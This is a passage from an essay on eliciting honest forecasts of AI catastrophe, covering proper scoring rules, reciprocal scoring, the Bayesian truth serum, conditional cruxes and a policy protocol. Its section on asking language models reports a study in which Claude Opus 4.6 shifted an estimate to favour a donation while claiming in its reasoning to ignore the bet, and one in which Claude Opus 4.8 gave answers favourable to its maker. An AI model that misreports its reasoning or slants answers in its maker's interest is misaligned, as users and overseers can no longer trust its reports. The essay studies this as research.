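That cost is very small for a small lie. A forecaster who believes 5% and says so expects to lose 0.0475 points. If she says 10%, she expects to lose 0.05. Now suppose she also gains bq points from reporting a higher number, perhaps because it helps her cause. She will choose the q that minimises

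(q − p)² − bq

which is q = p + b/2. With p = 5% and b = 0.1, her best report is 10%, twice what she believes. An executive who believes 5% and gains just as much from a *lower* number, so that b = −0.1, should report 0%.

The organisers can raise the stakes on the score. If they multiply them by ten and her outside gain stays the same, her best report falls from 10% to 5.5%. They can also keep her answer anonymous, which reduces b itself. Suppose she says 10% in public and 5% in private. If the private figure is honest, the difference measures how much campaigning added to her public figure.

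The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average score. Lehmann (2024) notes in a review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, that a proper rule guarantees honesty only for people who are neutral about risk. A cautious forecaster may move her forecast towards 50% to avoid a very bad score. Organisers can deal with this by letting the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize, so that there are only two outcomes and she wants the best chance of winning.

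A prize can still distort a forecast if it is worth more to the forecaster when the event happens. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, stress that utilities can affect a forecast in ways other than through the payments for it. A researcher whose savings are in AI shares might overstate the chance of a crash, because a prize would be most useful to her after one.

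For forecasts of extinction, the Brier score has the same defect as the betting market. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to incur the penalty (1 − q)², so the only loss a forecaster can suffer is q², and she avoids it by reporting zero. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who estimates the chance that her firm will go bankrupt this quarter and receives her bonus afterwards. She should say zero whatever she believes, because she gets the bonus only if the firm survives.

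Forecasters still do best by answering honestly when each question only has a chance of being scored. For example, organisers could ask about ten studies and check one chosen at random. But this works only if a question's chance of being scored doesn't depend on how it turns out.

### Questions that nobody can score in time

If the outcome will be known too late to score forecasts against it, organisers can score forecasters against one another. In *reciprocal scoring*, they divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same and report what she finds.

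Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* with ten questions whose answers would soon be known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, another could win $100 for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a draw in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the draw. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring but better than the draw.

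Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the answers of people they had reason to think were better informed than they were. AI experts might not consider any other group's median a better guide than their own judgment.

The bigger danger for AI forecasts is a shared bias, because a forecaster who is paid to predict the other group's answer should report 10% if she expects that answer, even if she believes 2%. If the organisers of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had paid each side to predict the other's final median, the concerned participants would have earned most by writing 0.12% and the sceptics by writing 20%. Organisers would need to mix the two sides and assign people to groups at random, and even then everyone would be predicting the views of whoever had been invited.

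Karger and colleagues list other weaknesses. Forecasters may hold back information that the other group is unlikely to have, make little effort, or coordinate with friends. To discourage withholding, they suggest large teams, which are more likely to find obscure information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For long-range questions about human survival, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring, alongside ordinary scoring of questions that events can settle.

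The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of catastrophe is above 5%. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Answering yes then adds log(0.30/0.20), about 0.41, to a respondent's score, while answering no adds log(0.70/0.80), about −0.13.

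This can reward honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who privately believes the risk is above 5% will usually expect more yes answers than her colleagues do, so she expects a yes to be surprisingly common. Prelec's proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, but people who argue about AI don't. The method also needs many respondents and a choice between fixed answers, so a survey would have to divide p(doom) into ranges.

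Few respondents could follow the scoring, and researchers usually just assure them that honest answers earn the most. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. In one experiment he reviews, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those who had to pay gave 44%. Among people told that honesty paid, the hypothetical figure was 47%. But the assurance can be false, since respondents may earn as much or more by agreeing on a dishonest answer. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend these methods yet.

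### Conditional forecasts

Organisers can also break a distant question into parts, some of which events will settle soon. In an illustration by Jhrosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She gives a crux question a 20% chance of a positive answer by 2030. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if the answer were positive and raise it to 29.7% if it were negative. Her numbers fit together:

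0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

In a matching example, a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% also gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, but would raise the 1% to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Questions like these are about 5–10% as informative as learning whether AI caused a catastrophe.

Several parts of such a forecast are hard to adjust for effect. Organisers can score the 20% estimate in 2030, when people will probably still care about money. The forecaster has also committed in advance to lowering her risk estimate if the reassuring event happens, so if she then stays at 25%, others can ask what she has since learned that cancels it out. If she had claimed an overall risk of 40% with the same conditional estimates, others could have spotted the mismatch, because no average of 6.2% and 29.7% can reach 40%. But someone who exaggerated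 both conditional estimates consistently would pass this check.

Answers to conditional questions about a policy can reflect the circumstances that would lead to it as well as its effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is convinced that mask mandates save lives but expects governments to impose them only when many people are dying. She may correctly predict more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't. A forecaster might likewise give a higher p(doom) for worlds in which governments pause AI because she expects them to pause only after a terrible accident. Asking what would happen if governments began a pause tomorrow, with everything else unchanged, comes much closer to measuring the effect of a pause.

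### Dividing the work

The forecaster doesn't have to decide what matters. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one, which expands on impact. They argued that the old bullet often failed to stop an attacker, while opponents argued that the new one caused needlessly severe injuries. Each side found experts to support its choice of bullet.

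In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described how they divided the question of which bullet a city's police should use. Officials and members of the public judged how much weight to give to stopping an attacker, limiting injuries and protecting bystanders. Separately, ballistics and medical experts rated about 80 bullets on those three qualities, without recommending one. Hammond and Adelman then combined the ratings, weighting the three qualities equally. They found a bullet that the experts expected to stop attackers better than the standard one without injuring them more severely, and the city council approved it.

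The study settled a real dispute, partly because people had assumed that a bullet had to injure an attacker more to stop him better. It didn't show that the experts' ratings were accurate. Weighting those three qualities equally was also a moral choice, and so was considering only those three.

Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that policymakers overlook such methods for coping with uncertain scientific judgments, and that using them is as necessary as reducing the uncertainty. This matters for AI because officials will have to make decisions long before forecasters agree.

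From 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz promoted a more public division, a *science court* in which advocates for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other before judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would report what was known and what wasn't, and leave policy decisions to others. A US government task force recommended an experiment in 1976, but the court never became a permanent institution. When Minnesota's governor proposed one for a dispute over a power line, the two sides couldn't agree on what it should consider.

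Kantrowitz still defended the principle in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995), where he blamed much modern pessimism on a failure to separate what is from what ought to be. The lawyer Thomas Field objected in *Scientific Facts vs. Political Values* (1997) that scientific advisers should not completely ignore what their advice implies. He is right that they should care about the implications, but they can act on that concern by checking a result twice or warning officials promptly, without changing the result.

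A harder problem for a science court is that people can rarely prove an absence. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines a claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Opponents could hardly prove that the juice causes no harm at all, and an AI company would have the same difficulty proving that its system will never resist control. The judges could report a probability instead of declaring one side right.

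### Asking a language model

AI systems don't have careers or pensions, so they may seem more impartial as forecasters. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 AI researcher survey's question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

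The narrow range doesn't make 10% more likely to be right. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, so they don't provide 241 independent opinions, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or other human forecasters. Kauk also doubts that the answers are independent judgments, and thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training. People who write about AI risk have the most influence on that average, and people who think the subject is silly probably write less about it.

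Other patterns are harder to interpret. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. More expensive models are usually more capable, so their estimates may reflect a better assessment of the danger, or more of the writing about it. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer persists. This would test independence much better than adding another hundred models.

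Models can also have preferences that affect their estimates. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different answers depending on which side helped the good cause. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and repeatedly revised its figure until it reached 36 million, while claiming in its summarised reasoning to be ignoring the bet.

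The same study found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no similar bias towards OpenAI. These results show that a forecaster can be biased even without a salary, though many of the effects were small and none of the tasks concerned extinction.

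A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, changing only what the answer would be used for, and measure how far the estimate moves. This works less well with people, who would remember the previous question. However, Betley and colleagues note that a steady answer is ambiguous, because the model may have no preference between the outcomes.

### A protocol

Suppose a government wants a forecast to help it decide whether to pause AI development. It could proceed as follows:

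1. Choose outcomes that people with different values could all recognise, such as fewer than a million people being alive in 2100. Ask for the risk if a pause begins tomorrow, and the risk if governments take no new precautions.
2. Recruit forecasters who disagree, and record any money, job or public reputation that depends on their answers. Collect their estimates privately before they discuss policy, both as percentages and as "1 in X", since the format can change small probabilities enormously.
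3. Ask each forecaster for several cruxes that events will settle within a few years, and for the risk given each answer. Return any numbers that don't fit together and let the forecaster correct them.
4. Pay for accuracy on the cruxes with a proper scoring rule, and make the payment large compared with what anyone could gain from a slanted answer. If reciprocal scoring is used for the distant questions, mix the two sides and also collect unpaid estimates for comparison.
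5. Ask other people, who answer to the public, how bad each outcome would be and how much a delay would cost. Keep their answers from the forecasters until the estimates are in.
6. Publish the probabilities and the weights separately, so that readers can replace either.

This would remove much of the incentive to misreport, but not the effects of wishful thinking. If hope has lowered a forecaster's sincere credence from 10% to 5%, even a perfect scoring rule will elicit 5%. Her record on the cruxes might eventually reveal the bias, if she makes the same kind of mistake about events in 2030 as about extinction. Whoever chooses the outcomes, cruxes and forecasters can also leave out a danger because they don't care about it.

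The most important number, the probability of catastrophe, also remains unchecked. If the crux in the institute's example gets a negative answer, the concerned participant should move to 29.7%. The organisers can pay her for having given that answer an 80% chance, but they can't effectively reward her for the 29.7%, because she wouldn't live to collect the money if the catastrophe came.
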